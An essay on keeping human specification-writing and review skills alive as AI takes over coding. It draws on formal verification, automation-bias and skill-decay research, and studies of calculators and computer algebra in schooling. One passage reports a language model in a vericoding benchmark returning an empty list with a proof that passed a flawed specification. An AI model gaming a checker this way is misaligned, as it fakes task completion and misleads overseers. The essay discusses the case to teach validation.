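# Keeping human specification skills alive when AI does most of the technical work

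## What specification skill is and how skills fade

A specification is a precise statement of what a program, proof or system must do, separate from how it does it. Specification skill is the ability to write such statements and to judge whether someone else's captures what people want. Programmers and mathematicians usually pick it up while writing code and proofs. AI systems now do a large share of that writing, so an overseer, the person who directs AI work and accepts or rejects the results, may go months without writing any code or proofs. Whether specification skill survives this change is an empirical question. Much of the relevant evidence is indirect and comes from industrial automation, experiments on forgetting, and doctors, students and programmers who worked with a tool and then had to manage without it.

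### A specification for sorting

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output list must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The writer left out the requirement that the output contain exactly the input's items, because it was too obvious to think of. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a paper on checking sorting programs by computer, includes both requirements. It defines a function f as a sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l (the same items, perhaps in another order) and f(l) is in increasing order.

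Even "the same items" must be specified carefully. Requiring every item in either list to appear in the other is enough if the input has no repeats. But if the input contains two fives, a program can drop one and still satisfy the requirement.

Mistakes of this kind happen in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications, which are written in a notation that a computer can check work against. They asked for programs together with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met the specifications. One specification, taken from an earlier benchmark, was for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It did include a clause about contents, which required that a number be in the result if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. A model answered with a program that always returns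 the empty list, plus a proof, and the proof checker accepted both.

No number x is in the empty list, so the first half of the clause is false for every x. Each x occurs there zero times, not once, so the second half is false too. Two false statements are equivalent, so the clause holds for every x, and the empty list is trivially in order. The mistake is putting "exactly once" inside the condition for membership, which lets a program omit any number from the result. Splitting the clause fixes this: a number is in the result if and only if it is in the input, and, separately, no number occurs in the result more than once.

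The program passed verification, which checks that the work meets the specification, but it would have failed validation, which checks that the specification captures what people actually want. This can easily happen, and a proof can make it worse. Because a proof covers all inputs and tests cover only a few, anyone who saw only the word "verified" would trust this useless program more than an ordinary untested one. A single worked example would have exposed the problem, and the file contained one in a comment, with 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123 as the expected output.

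Bursuc and colleagues deliberately kept flawed specifications in their benchmark, because repairing them is part of the job. They inspected a random sample of translated specifications by hand and found a handful with trivial solutions. One specification, for convolution, which combines two lists of numbers into a third, fixed only the length of the output, so a list of zeros would satisfy it. Some of these faults came from a language model's sloppy translation between notations, and others from incomplete originals written by people.

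Writing a specification and reviewing one draw on much the same knowledge, but someone good at one may not be good at the other. The writer starts from an intention and has to notice the requirements she takes for granted. The reviewer starts from a text that already looks complete and has to imagine a program that satisfies every word of it but is still no good. One way to do this is to look for the program that does the least work while still meeting the specification. Someone who would never forget the contents clause in her own specification might well overlook a badly worded one in someone else's.

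### What AI leaves to people

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. One employee it quotes had not written any code for about five months. An AI laboratory is an early adopter, so the figure is not an estimate for the software industry, but the division of labour is clear enough, with people supplying the goal and no longer needing to supply the method. In a separate analysis of sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions.

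Specification means stating the goal precisely. AI systems are starting to do this work too. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two round-tables, each with roughly 30 to 40 researchers and practitioners. Agents can already infer specifications from documentation, code and bug reports, and the article concludes that the defining human skill will be judging whether those specifications capture what the user meant. This conclusion is informed opinion rather than measurement. The participants also observed that developers increasingly accept AI-generated code with little scrutiny. There is a tension in their advice on education, which is that engineers need not become experts in formal methods but must understand formal specifications deeply. It is not obvious how engineers would gain that understanding if agents both write the code and draft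 the specifications.

### Deskilling and its lookalikes

Writers on medicine have developed most of the vocabulary for what might go wrong. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) attributes this warning to Oettl and colleagues, who worried about trainees being introduced to AI-assisted workflows too early. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) adds mis-skilling, in which a tool's wrong or biased output becomes part of how a person later reasons.

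All three could happen to people who work with specifications. A programmer with twenty years' experience might stop noticing missing clauses, while a new graduate might never learn to look for them. Someone who has read hundreds of AI-written specifications with "exactly once" in the wrong place might start putting it there too.

Lost skill is hard to recognise from outside because other things cause the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer approves the "increasing order" specification without noticing that it omits the items. She may have lost the ability to see the gap. She may still have that ability but have skimmed, late in the day, after a hundred correct specifications. Or she may have deferred to an AI checker that had marked the specification as complete.

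That last possibility is automation bias, which means accepting a tool's wrong advice or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Greengrass uses the standard names for these two forms, commission and omission. The bias need not mean incompetence, since experts show it too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for that finding, and the review also found that training and instructions have not prevented the bias. Gan and Gan separate three cases: experts who have lost track of what is happening at the moment, reviewers who trust the aid too much, and reviewers whose own ability has declined.

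One can test whether a reviewer has lost the skill by switching the tool off and giving her enough time and a reason to care. If she now finds the gap she missed, she still has the skill, and the pattern of her earlier mistakes helps show why she missed it. Under automation bias, mistakes cluster where the tool was wrong or gave no warning, whereas a tired or hurried reviewer misses things everywhere. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Practice might restore a lost skill, but it would do little for someone who is only short of time and, on Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence, not much for someone who defers to the tool.

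One category can also lead to another. Greengrass describes clinicians who hand over the reasoning and then also the job of asking whether it is good enough. A reviewer who does that for long enough may end up deskilled, even if she was only trusting at first.

### Bainbridge's argument

The concern is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants where automatic control had replaced manual control, with examples from the flight deck. Designers of these plants automate what they can, leaving the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails.

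An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill to bring the process back to a steady state and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that both depend on use. An experienced operator changes the plant's output smoothly in a few moves, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often. They learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works, so they will retain little from classroom teaching without exercises. Yet operators take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation.

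Bainbridge also saw the generational problem now called never-skilling. Most of the people monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s had run them by hand, and they relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the largest investment in training humans.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from a modest number of cited studies and did not measure operators losing their skills. Gan and Gan have since modelled the last irony mathematically. In their numerical example, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. But the first organisation finds it economical to stop routine practice. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation detects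 21.5% of errors and the second detects 75.0%. These numbers follow from assumed costs and decay rates, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of its size.

Bainbridge's argument does not automatically apply to specification. The plant operator stops practising the skills an emergency will demand, whereas overseers of AI coding still state what they want every day and stop only coding and proving. The argument therefore needs a further premise. One possibility is that AI will draft the specifications too, as the round-table participants expect. Another is that people learn where specifications go wrong by trying to build and prove things against them. This is plausible, since seeing a program meet its specification but misbehave because a clause is missing is one of the best ways to learn why the clause matters, but it needs evidence. Specification skills might even improve,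 because people with no code to write could spend their time on specifications.

An overseer can usually think about a specification for an hour, while a plant operator may have only minutes to respond to a problem. But alarms warn the operator when a plant fails, whereas an overseer gets no such warning about a wrong specification because the proof still passes.

### How fast unused skills decay

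The most-cited numbers on skill decay come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports its results in detail. Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 data points from 53 articles that compared people's performance after training with their performance after a period without using the skill. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far scores spread around their average.

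After less than a day of disuse, people had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations). After more than a year, they had lost 1.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of people at the end of training scored above the level to which the average person had then fallen. Cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving and decision-making, showed an average loss of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks, which require strength, endurance and coordination. The loss was 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. Judging a specification is a cognitive task in which accuracy is what counts, so it belongs to the group with the larger loss in both comparisons.

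The exact values deserve caution. Tatel notes that 51% of the data points involved a week of disuse or less and only 2% involved more than a year, so the figure of 1.40 rests on about four data points. The cognitive tasks also included memorising nonsense syllables, which is very different from reading a specification. A 2013 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, limited to tasks relevant to organisations, found a smaller loss of 0.71 after three to six months and had no data beyond that. It too found that people retained physical tasks better than cognitive ones.

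*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis that grew out of Tatel's dissertation, draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. It covers only skills with a motor component, so it provides no half-life for reading specifications.

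In the oldest studies that Tatel reviews, psychologists taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and started again. They had got worse, but relearning took less time than learning had. An overseer whose skills have faded might therefore recover fairly quickly with a refresher, but this doesn't help someone who never had the skill.

A bigger difference between these studies and AI-assisted work is that their subjects stopped using the skill entirely. Arthur and colleagues excluded any study without a clear period of non-use. Someone who reviews AI-drafted specifications all day is still doing part of the task, which might maintain the skill or might exercise only the habit of approving. We can't tell which from decay curves measured after complete disuse.

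### What a study must contain to show skill loss

Researchers have to test people with the tool off, because they want to measure unaided performance and a score with the tool on mixes the person's contribution with the tool's. As Gan and Gan note, a person may perform better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and a single assisted measurement cannot reveal this. Tests for reviewers should include sound specifications as well as faulty ones, since otherwise someone who rejects everything gets full marks.

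A low unaided score is hard to interpret without a comparison. To measure deskilling, researchers can compare people's scores with their own from before they had the tool, ideally alongside a similar group that continued without it. A baseline alone doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, the colonoscopists' unaided detection rate fell after AI assistance was introduced, but their effort or mix of patients might also have changed. In never-skilling, people never acquired the skill, so there is no earlier score to use. Researchers have to compare them with people who learned the same material without the tool, preferably after random assignment.

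Enough time also has to pass before the test. People forget little within a day, so a test on the same afternoon can show that a novice failed to learn, but not that an established skill has decayed. For experienced people the interval should probably run to months. People also relearn while they take the test, so a long session can hide the loss it is supposed to measure. This makes performance on the first few items the most informative, but old habits also show most there. Greengrass suggests that clinicians used to step-by-step prompts may keep working one step at a time when the prompts disappear, instead of planning ahead. On the first day without the tool, that would look just like lost skill. A second test a week later could help distinguish habit from lost skill, though some relearning would happen in between.

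## Calculators and computer algebra in mathematics courses

Mathematics teachers faced a version of the overseer's problem long before AI could write programs. A computer algebra system (CAS) is software that manipulates formulas symbolically, for example by solving equations or integrating. The first one for microcomputers, muMATH, came out in 1979. Murphy's *Computer Algebra Systems in Calculus Reform* describes how calculus teachers soon began to build courses around such software. The teachers wanted to know whether students who left the algebra to a machine would still understand calculus, and whether they could do any of it by hand.

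Calculus makes it fairly easy to test procedural and conceptual knowledge separately. The derivative of a function is its rate of change. Suppose the cost in dollars of making q lamps is 500 + 3q + 0.01q². A student who knows the rules can find the derivative, 3 + 0.02q, and work out that it equals 5 when q is 100. Education researchers call this procedural knowledge. She needs conceptual knowledge to understand that the next lamp will cost about $5 to make, so the firm loses money if it sells that lamp for $4. A computer algebra system (CAS) can find the 5, but she still has to realise that she needs the derivative.

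Specification skill seems closer to knowing what the 5 means than to finding it. If students can learn what such a number means with little hand calculation, that is some evidence against the idea that people must write code and proofs themselves to specify well. This evidence is far from conclusive, because most calculus exercises state the goal, whereas a specification writer has to supply it.

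### Concepts first, hand skills last

*Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus Using the Computer* (Heid, 1988) reports the best-known experiment. Two classes at the University of Maryland, totalling 39 students, spent the first 12 weeks of a 15-week course on concepts and applications, using muMATH and graphing programs for the routine manipulation. They learned to differentiate and integrate by hand only in the last three weeks. A traditional class of 100 students practised these skills for all 15 weeks. Both groups then took the same final exam in routine skills, which the traditional class's instructor had written.

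Heid's students showed a better understanding of the concepts than the other class and did almost as well on the exam, where the difference was not statistically significant. They had spent a fifth as many weeks on the skills it tested. Because the exam suited the other class, this result is strong in one respect.

The study was small, though, for a claim that two groups performed about equally. With 39 students against 100, a true gap of 0.37 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Heid also designed and taught the experimental course and wrote some of the conceptual questions, while someone else taught the comparison class. A teacher with a new idea may explain concepts unusually well, with or without a computer. The final exam came straight after three weeks of work on exactly the skills it tested, so it couldn't detect whether skills learned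 that quickly might also fade quickly.

Murphy describes a similar result that Dubinsky and Schwingendorf got at Purdue University. They reserved the last two weeks of the first semester for hand techniques, and their students averaged 75% on the departmental exam, compared with 69% for the whole department. In the second semester they cut the time for hand techniques to one week, and their students still matched the departmental average.

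The experiments suggest that hand practice can come late and take much less time than teachers had assumed, at least for passing an exam soon afterwards. All the students did eventually practise by hand, so the experiments don't show what happens to people who skip it.

It is also hard to say why Heid's students understood more, because her course differed from the traditional one in order and emphasis as well as software. Judson tried the same reordering in 1988 and found no gain in understanding and no substantial loss in computation. Cooley (1997), in *Evaluating Student Understanding in a Calculus Course*, came closer to isolating the software's effect by teaching two sections from the same materials and giving only one of them Mathematica, a more modern CAS. The Mathematica section understood certain key topics better, so the software may have helped.

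Palmiter's experiment, reported in her 1986 dissertation and a 1991 article, looks more dramatic. One class learned integral calculus with a CAS called MACSYMA, and Palmiter tested them after five weeks. She tested a traditional class after ten weeks. According to Murphy, the MACSYMA students did significantly better on conceptual problems, which they answered without a computer, and on computational problems, though they had the computer for those.

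The conceptual score measures unaided performance, and it is impressive given that the course was half as long. The computational score shows that students with MACSYMA can integrate better than students without it, as expected, but it does not measure whether they could integrate by hand. The shorter course also gave the MACSYMA students less time to forget, since they had met the earliest material at most five weeks before the test, compared with up to ten weeks for the traditional students.

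### Seven months later

Few of the calculus studies followed up with students after the course ended. Garner and Garner (2001) did so in *Retention of Concepts and Skills in Traditional and Reformed Applied Calculus*, a study at a large private university in the western United States. Some students had taken a traditional course and others a "reform" course, which put more weight on concepts and applications, had students work in groups, and relied heavily on graphing calculators. The traditional course did not use graphing features or allow graphing calculators in its exams. Seven months after the courses ended, 57 reform students and 51 traditional students took a written test, with calculators allowed.

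| Average score | Reform course | Traditional course |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual questions (out of 32) | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Procedural questions (out of 21) | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Whole test, including mixed questions (out of 67) | 25.9 | 25.1 |

The groups differed by about half a standard deviation on both conceptual and procedural questions, but in opposite directions, so there was little difference overall. Both groups had forgotten much of the material or had never learned it, since 73% of the students scored half marks or less.

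Garner and Garner also interviewed eight students from each course. Those from the reform course were more confident explaining what a derivative is, and more inclined to estimate a slope from two nearby points than to differentiate. One traditional student could still find derivatives and areas between curves but said, "I just can't remember what it means". But all eight traditional students mentioned that derivatives and integrals are opposites, the central fact of the subject, and only four of the reform students did.

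Even combined with Heid's result, the study can't establish that hand skills learned late, or with little practice, wear off while understanding lasts, because it has no scores from the end of the courses. The reform students may have been worse at procedures all along. They also differed from the traditional students in much more than their use of a tool, and one of the two researchers taught all of them. Participants were paid volunteers who had passed with at least a C, and only about a fifth of the 782 students enrolled had offered to take part.

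Grades in later courses are another sign of what students retain. *Differences in Learning Outcomes* (Roddick, 2001) compared Ohio State University students who had taken a Mathematica-based calculus course with those who had taken the traditional one. The traditional students did better in the introductory differential equations course, and the Mathematica students did better in the first physics course. The obvious explanation is that differential equations, as usually taught, requires a lot of manipulation by hand, while physics requires students to turn situations into mathematics. But grades are a rough measure, and they depend on what each course rewards and which tools it allows.

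The physics result is more encouraging for specification, because deciding which equation describes a falling object is a little like deciding which clauses describe a sorted list. The differential equations result shows that later work may draw on hand skills in ways that course designers don't foresee.

### What the pooled studies measure

There is much more research on school calculators than on CAS. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies from 1984 to mid-2000, and Ellington published an article based on it in 2003. The analysis separates studies that let students use calculators on the test from those that did not.

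Students who had been taught with calculators improved at both routine operations and problem-solving, at every grade and ability level, when they could use calculators in the test. When they could not, problem-solving still improved in all grades, and paper-and-pencil skills improved among low-ability students and average high-school students. Average students in the lower grades and high-ability students in all grades showed no change in routine operations.

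Ellington found no group whose unaided skills had suffered. An earlier meta-analysis by Hembree and Dessart in 1986 had similar results, except that sustained calculator use in Grade 4, when children are about nine or ten, appeared to hinder average students' basic skills. If that finding is real, it fits the pattern of never-skilling, because children of that age are still learning arithmetic by hand. But a negative result in one grade among many could also be due to chance.

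These results are reassuring about adding calculators to traditional instruction, where the children still learned arithmetic by hand. The studies don't show how those children would have fared if they had stopped doing sums, which would be closer to the position of an overseer who has stopped writing code altogether.

The studies also provide little evidence on whether the skills last or transfer to new kinds of problem. Ellington found too little data on retention for a statistically significant result, and too little on transfer to analyse at all. Most of the studies are also old. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) point out in *When calculators lie* that more recent work has linked calculator use to weaker mathematical skills. That link is a correlation, however, and students who find arithmetic hard have more reason to use a calculator.

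The research on CAS has the same gaps, and pooling the results can hide them. Suppose half the studies in a meta-analysis test students with the software and find a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, while the other half test them without it and find a loss of 0.1. The average is a gain of 0.2, even though the students know slightly less than they would have without the software and do better only when they can use it. A meta-analyst can avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds of test separately, as Ellington did, but only if there are enough studies of each kind.

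Separating them would not solve the problem of timing. Most course evaluations end with the course, when students have just revised, so pooling more of them won't reveal a gap that opens over the following year. Comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret, because a CAS course usually brings new exercises, group work and a keen instructor along with the software. Ganter's 1997 review of 127 calculus projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, which Garner and Garner summarise, found that projects using technology generally improved conceptual understanding and left procedural skill the same or slightly lower. This fits the individual experiments well, but it describes the effects of whole courses, measured mostly when they ended.

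Testing people with the tool present can be useful. In *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance* (2015), Boyle and Farreras randomly assigned 200 college students to groups, and those with a calculator scored higher. Scores earned with a calculator show an employer what people can do with one, but not how well they perform without it.

Mathematicians disagree about how to test students who learn with computer algebra systems (CAS). Marshall, Buteau and colleagues (2012), in *Do mathematicians integrate computer algebra systems in university teaching?*, compared a survey of about 1,100 mathematicians with 204 papers on teaching with CAS, and the papers raised assessment more often than any other issue. They quote one mathematician, Wilson, who argued that the true test of classroom technology is whether students do better on traditional exams. Others thought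 that exams had to change with the technology. Examination boards that ban CAS from some exams but not others have in effect accepted part of each view. The case for testing overseers of AI without the tool is that they are supposed to catch its mistakes.

### Calculators that give wrong answers

LaCour and colleagues tested whether college students catch a calculator's mistakes by programming an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to some questions. Reys and colleagues in 1984, and Glasgow and Reys in 1998, had also used rigged calculators to see how far numerate people defer to a calculator.

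In the first experiment, 120 students used a calculator that added 15% to the answer on two of six problems. Students counted as suspicious if they entered the right answer despite the display or typed the calculation in again. In the second experiment, with another 120 students, the calculator added 120% on the same two problems, and on two others it gave answers of the wrong kind, such as a negative number where the answer had to be positive.

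| Calculation | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious, among those who used the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 (first experiment) | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (first experiment) | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1994 − 1942 (second experiment) | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (second experiment) | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 (second experiment) | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
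| 0.5 × 0.9 (second experiment) | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

These numbers are low even though the definition of suspicion is generous. A student who typed the subtraction again, saw 60 again and wrote it down counted as suspicious. When the students could comment at the end, only 4 of the 120 in the first experiment said they had doubted the calculator. Errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had also raised little suspicion in pilot studies, so the researchers went up to 120%.

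The students also answered 28 questions on numeracy, and those who scored higher were more likely to be suspicious of the calculator's answers. Each additional point multiplied the odds of suspicion by about 1.1 to 1.3, depending on the experiment. Numeracy made no detectable difference to whether students used the calculator.

The wording of the problem also mattered. Half the students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, and the other half had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The wording made no significant difference in the first experiment, where the wrong answer was 60, a plausible age for a grandmother. It made a large difference in the second, because the wrong answer was 114, an implausible age. When LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments, they found that the larger error significantly increased suspicion only when the problem also described a familiar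 situation.

The students were working for course credit, so low motivation might explain their lack of suspicion. In a third experiment with 122 students, high scorers had a chance of winning a $5 gift card. The group scored about half a standard deviation higher on the numeracy questions than students in the earlier experiments, but they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator. The incentive apparently led them to put more effort into the mathematics but not into checking the calculator. Five dollars is a small incentive, though, and people whose jobs depend on the answer might behave differently.

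The study did not test these students without the calculator, so it can't separate automation bias from a lack of skill. LaCour and colleagues say the students may have lacked a feel for what the answers should look like, or may have had it but used it less with a calculator in front of them. The subtraction problem suggests the second explanation, because most college students can surely work out 1994 minus 1942. Dividing 6,766 by 12 is harder, so a lack of skill may have played a larger part there.

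Students made a different kind of mistake on one question in the second experiment, which asked them to simplify −5.25² and for which the calculator gave correct results. By convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative, but only 7 of the 120 students got it right. Most entered 5.25 × 5.25, got the correct product, and left it positive because they thought the minus signs cancelled. In software terms, their calculation would have passed verification but failed validation, because they had misread the expression and checking the calculator's arithmetic would not have revealed that.

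### Estimating before looking at the answer

Someone who makes a rough estimate first can catch most of the wrong answers in these experiments with very little work and no long division. Dividing 7,200 by 12 gives 600, and 6,766 is less than 7,200, so the answer must be below 600, not 648. Half of 0.9 must be less than 0.9, which rules out 3.45. From 1942 to 1992 is 50 years, so 60 is too many for 1994. The first of these estimates is enough to catch an error that 93% of the calculator's users let through.

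People seldom do this unprompted. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it. In their first experiment, they tried to encourage estimation by making the calculator wait four seconds before displaying anything, hoping students would start working out the answer in their heads. The delay had no significant effect on suspicion. It seems that people need to be asked for an estimate, not just given time to form one. The experiments did not include a group that had to write down an estimate, so they don't show how much that would help.

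Some teachers ask students to check a calculator's answer against a rough estimate. In a contribution to Koepf's *Computer Algebra in Education*, Waits describes a problem in which a CAS calculator evaluates an integral, the area under a curve, and returns −π²/18 + π√3/3 − 1. Few people can tell by looking whether that is sensible. Waits would have students sketch the curve, notice that the region is roughly a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1, and estimate the area as 0.25. The exact expression comes to about 0.27, so it is plausible. If the calculator had lost the first minus sign, the expression would come to about 1.36, and students would know that something was wrong. The estimate is too rough to rule out a closer wrong answer, such as 0.29.

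Estimating an area this way requires understanding what an integral is, but no skill at integrating. This gives some support to the hope that overseers can judge work they could no longer do themselves, and it fits with the reform students' habit of estimating slopes. But an estimate can only show whether the answer is about the right size, and many faults in programs and proofs don't change the size of anything.

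The nearest equivalent for a specification is a handful of worked examples that the reviewer writes before reading the draft. She can then check that the draft accepts the outputs she wants and rejects the ones she doesn't. This check would have exposed the duplicate-removing specification in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark. Examples also turn a logical formula into something the reader already has expectations about, as the grandmother did for the subtraction. The calculator experiments make this approach promising, but they involved arithmetic that most of the students had known since childhood. A reviewer's expectations about an unfamiliar program may be much less reliable.

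## School examinations with and without computer algebra

Students practise what they expect an examination to test, so an examination board that allows or bans a tool decides how a whole year group practises, including students whose teachers have no interest in whether it is used. The classroom experiments with computer algebra, by contrast, mostly involved small groups taught by keen instructors.

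### Victoria's two papers

In the Australian state of Victoria, about 16,000 final-year students a year take Mathematical Methods, a course in functions, algebra, calculus and probability. They sit two papers. Examination 1 lasts an hour, carries 40 marks and allows no technology. Examination 2 lasts two hours, carries 80 marks and assumes that every student has a computer algebra system (CAS). This arrangement began in 2006, when the Victorian Curriculum and Assessment Authority (VCAA) was phasing CAS in and some people feared that students who learned with it would be unable to do algebra by hand.

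From 2006 to 2009, schools could choose between a CAS version of the course and one with graphics calculators, which plot curves and compute numbers but do not manipulate formulas. Students in both versions sat the same technology-free paper. *Mathematical Methods and Mathematical Methods Computer Algebra System (CAS) 2006* (Norton, Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues) compared the two groups' results in the first year, and *The 2007 Common Technology Free Examination for Victorian Certificate of Education (VCE)* (Leigh-Lancaster, Norton and colleagues, 2008) compared them in the second.

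| Average mark without technology (out of 40) | CAS course | Graphics-calculator course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 21.2 (538 students) | 21.1 (16,057 students) |
| 2007 | 18.6 (1,528 students) | 16.9 (13,705 students) |

In 2007 the CAS students were ahead by about 0.14 standard deviations. The lead was statistically significant, but the software may explain little of it, because the same students had also scored slightly higher, by 0.12 standard deviations, on the mathematics part of a general achievement test that June. The pattern continued until 2009, when more than 7,000 students took the CAS course. According to *Computer algebra systems permitted but are they used*, the two groups had similar results on matched questions throughout, and any differences favoured the CAS students, even after controlling for general mathematical ability.

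Schools chose their course rather than being assigned one at random. Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues suggest that high-achieving schools tended to stay with the older course because their students already did well in it, and that low-achieving schools may also have been cautious about switching. The early CAS schools may also have had unusually enthusiastic mathematics teachers, which a test of students' ability would not measure. Because whole schools made the choice, the 1,528 students provide less independent evidence than the same number of students choosing individually would.

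A bigger problem is that these students hadn't stopped practising by hand, so their results don't show what happens when people do. Both courses required the same hand skills, and both groups knew that a third of their examination marks depended on a paper without technology. The paper that measured their hand skills therefore also gave them a reason to practise. Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues suggest that the shared requirements account for the similar results. No group in Victoria learned with CAS and then took a hand test it had not prepared for.

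The result is encouraging, however, as evidence about a practice regime. With an hour-long compulsory paper at the end of the course, students in ordinary schools could use computer algebra systems (CAS) for much of their work and still do algebra by hand as well as students without CAS. The comparison doesn't show how long they kept the skill after leaving school.

The choice of tool can also affect which methods students learn. On the 2006 papers that allowed technology, the CAS students did better overall on the questions common to both groups, but much worse on two linked questions about conditional probability. Norton and colleagues attributed this to the syllabus. The graphics-calculator course taught students to draw a tree diagram, which suited the questions. The CAS course also taught a method using matrices, which made the questions harder.

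Some students turned to the calculator when it couldn't help. A 2011 question asked for a range of values of an unknown constant in a cubic equation. Many students tried to solve the equation for x on the calculator, which the hand-held models of the time couldn't do. They could have found the answer by sketching the curve and thinking about what happens as it moves up or down. Only 52% of students got the question right.

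VCAA has kept the technology-free paper. Its *2023 VCE Mathematical Methods 1 external assessment report* describes nine short-answer questions, which students answered without technology or notes, and its *Mathematical Methods MA142* (2025) is a marking guide for a more recent sitting. Weiss (2024), in *The Impact of Computer Algebra Systems in Assessment in Undergraduate Calculus*, reports that Western Australia and Tasmania also assume CAS in one examination and exclude it from another, while South Australia and Queensland allow graphics calculators but not CAS, and New South Wales allows only scientific calculators.

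Western Australia's examiners complained in SCSA's *2018 MAM ATAR course summary examination report* that some candidates had given ridiculous answers without checking why. They advised future candidates, "Do not blindly believe an answer from the calculator." The examiners didn't say how many candidates did this, but their complaint fits what LaCour and colleagues found with their rigged calculators. Apparently a compulsory test of hand skills doesn't ensure that students will use those skills to check the calculator.

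### "Solve" in Danish classrooms

Denmark first allowed calculators with computer algebra systems (CAS) in its upper secondary leaving examination in 2001. Brown found in *The transition from scientific calculators to computer algebra systems* that the questions had changed little. A 2005 reform made CAS part of the curriculum as well as the examinations. In 2007, Norton and colleagues expected that by 2008 the Danish examination would have one part without technology and one that assumed CAS. Weiss's thesis includes Denmark among the countries that permit CAS in at least some examinations.

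Researchers there have described what can go wrong when students use CAS heavily. *CAS-Induced Difficulties in Learning Mathematics?* (Jankvist and Misfeldt, 2015) discusses a student who used the deSolve command, which solves differential equations (equations that relate a quantity to its rate of change). In Weiss's account, the student typed x instead of y on the right-hand side and so gave the software a different type of equation.

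Such a slip can have large consequences. Suppose a colony of bacteria grows at a rate of 0.1y per hour, where y is its current size and x is the time in hours. The equation is y′ = 0.1y, and its solutions, y = Ce^(0.1x), grow exponentially. If a student types y′ = 0.1x instead, the software correctly solves the wrong equation and returns y = 0.05x² + C, which grows far more slowly in the long run. The same command accepts either equation, whereas a student solving by hand would have to look at the right-hand side to choose a method, and might notice the slip.

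In *What happens when CAS procedures are objectified?*, Jankvist, Misfeldt and Sánchez Aguilar examine what students come to think solving means. Teachers reported that Danish students had started to say "jeg solver", meaning that they apply the solve command, instead of "jeg løser", the normal Danish for "I solve". A number solves an equation if the equation is true when you substitute it. A student who thinks of solving only as pressing a key may not know this, and so may be unable to make this easy check of her answer. The article is a theoretical analysis and does not measure how many students think this way.

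*The Didactical Contract Surrounding CAS when Changing Teachers in the Classroom* describes three episodes in a Danish class that had recently changed teachers. The new teacher, who worked with the researchers on the article, had run into severe difficulties. Students had lost skills and confidence, and had lost sight of the mathematical objects they were working with. The change of teacher makes it hard to know how much of this was due to computer algebra, since students and teacher also had different expectations of each other.

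Textbooks changed too. Jankvist and Misfeldt read 33 books to examine the effects of the 2005 reform (*CAS Assisted Proofs in Upper Secondary School Mathematics Textbooks*, 2019). In related work that Weiss summarises, they found that some books left steps of a proof to the software, which in some cases gave "a proof that may convince, not a proof that explains". A reader who only sees the software confirm a step doesn't learn why the proof needs a particular condition.

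These Danish studies show how a student can get an answer without being able to explain or judge it, but not how common this is. They also can't show that Danish students were worse off than students in Victoria, because the two groups never took the same test. But if Denmark did introduce its two-part examination as planned, these difficulties arose, or at least persisted, in a system that already tested students without aids.

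### Sorting tasks by whether to keep them

A board that sets a technology-free examination has to decide what belongs in it. *Indispensable Manual Calculation Skills in a CAS-Environment*, by Herget, Heugl and colleagues, reports the results of a two-day discussion held around 2000 among four mathematics educators from Germany and Austria. They imagined an examination that banned even simple calculators, then sorted possible questions into three "pots": questions they would ask in that examination, calculations they would leave to software, and questions they disagreed about or couldn't place.

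| Do by hand | Leave to software | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 15 | Factor 30 | Elementary steps are indispensable, but repeated ones are not |
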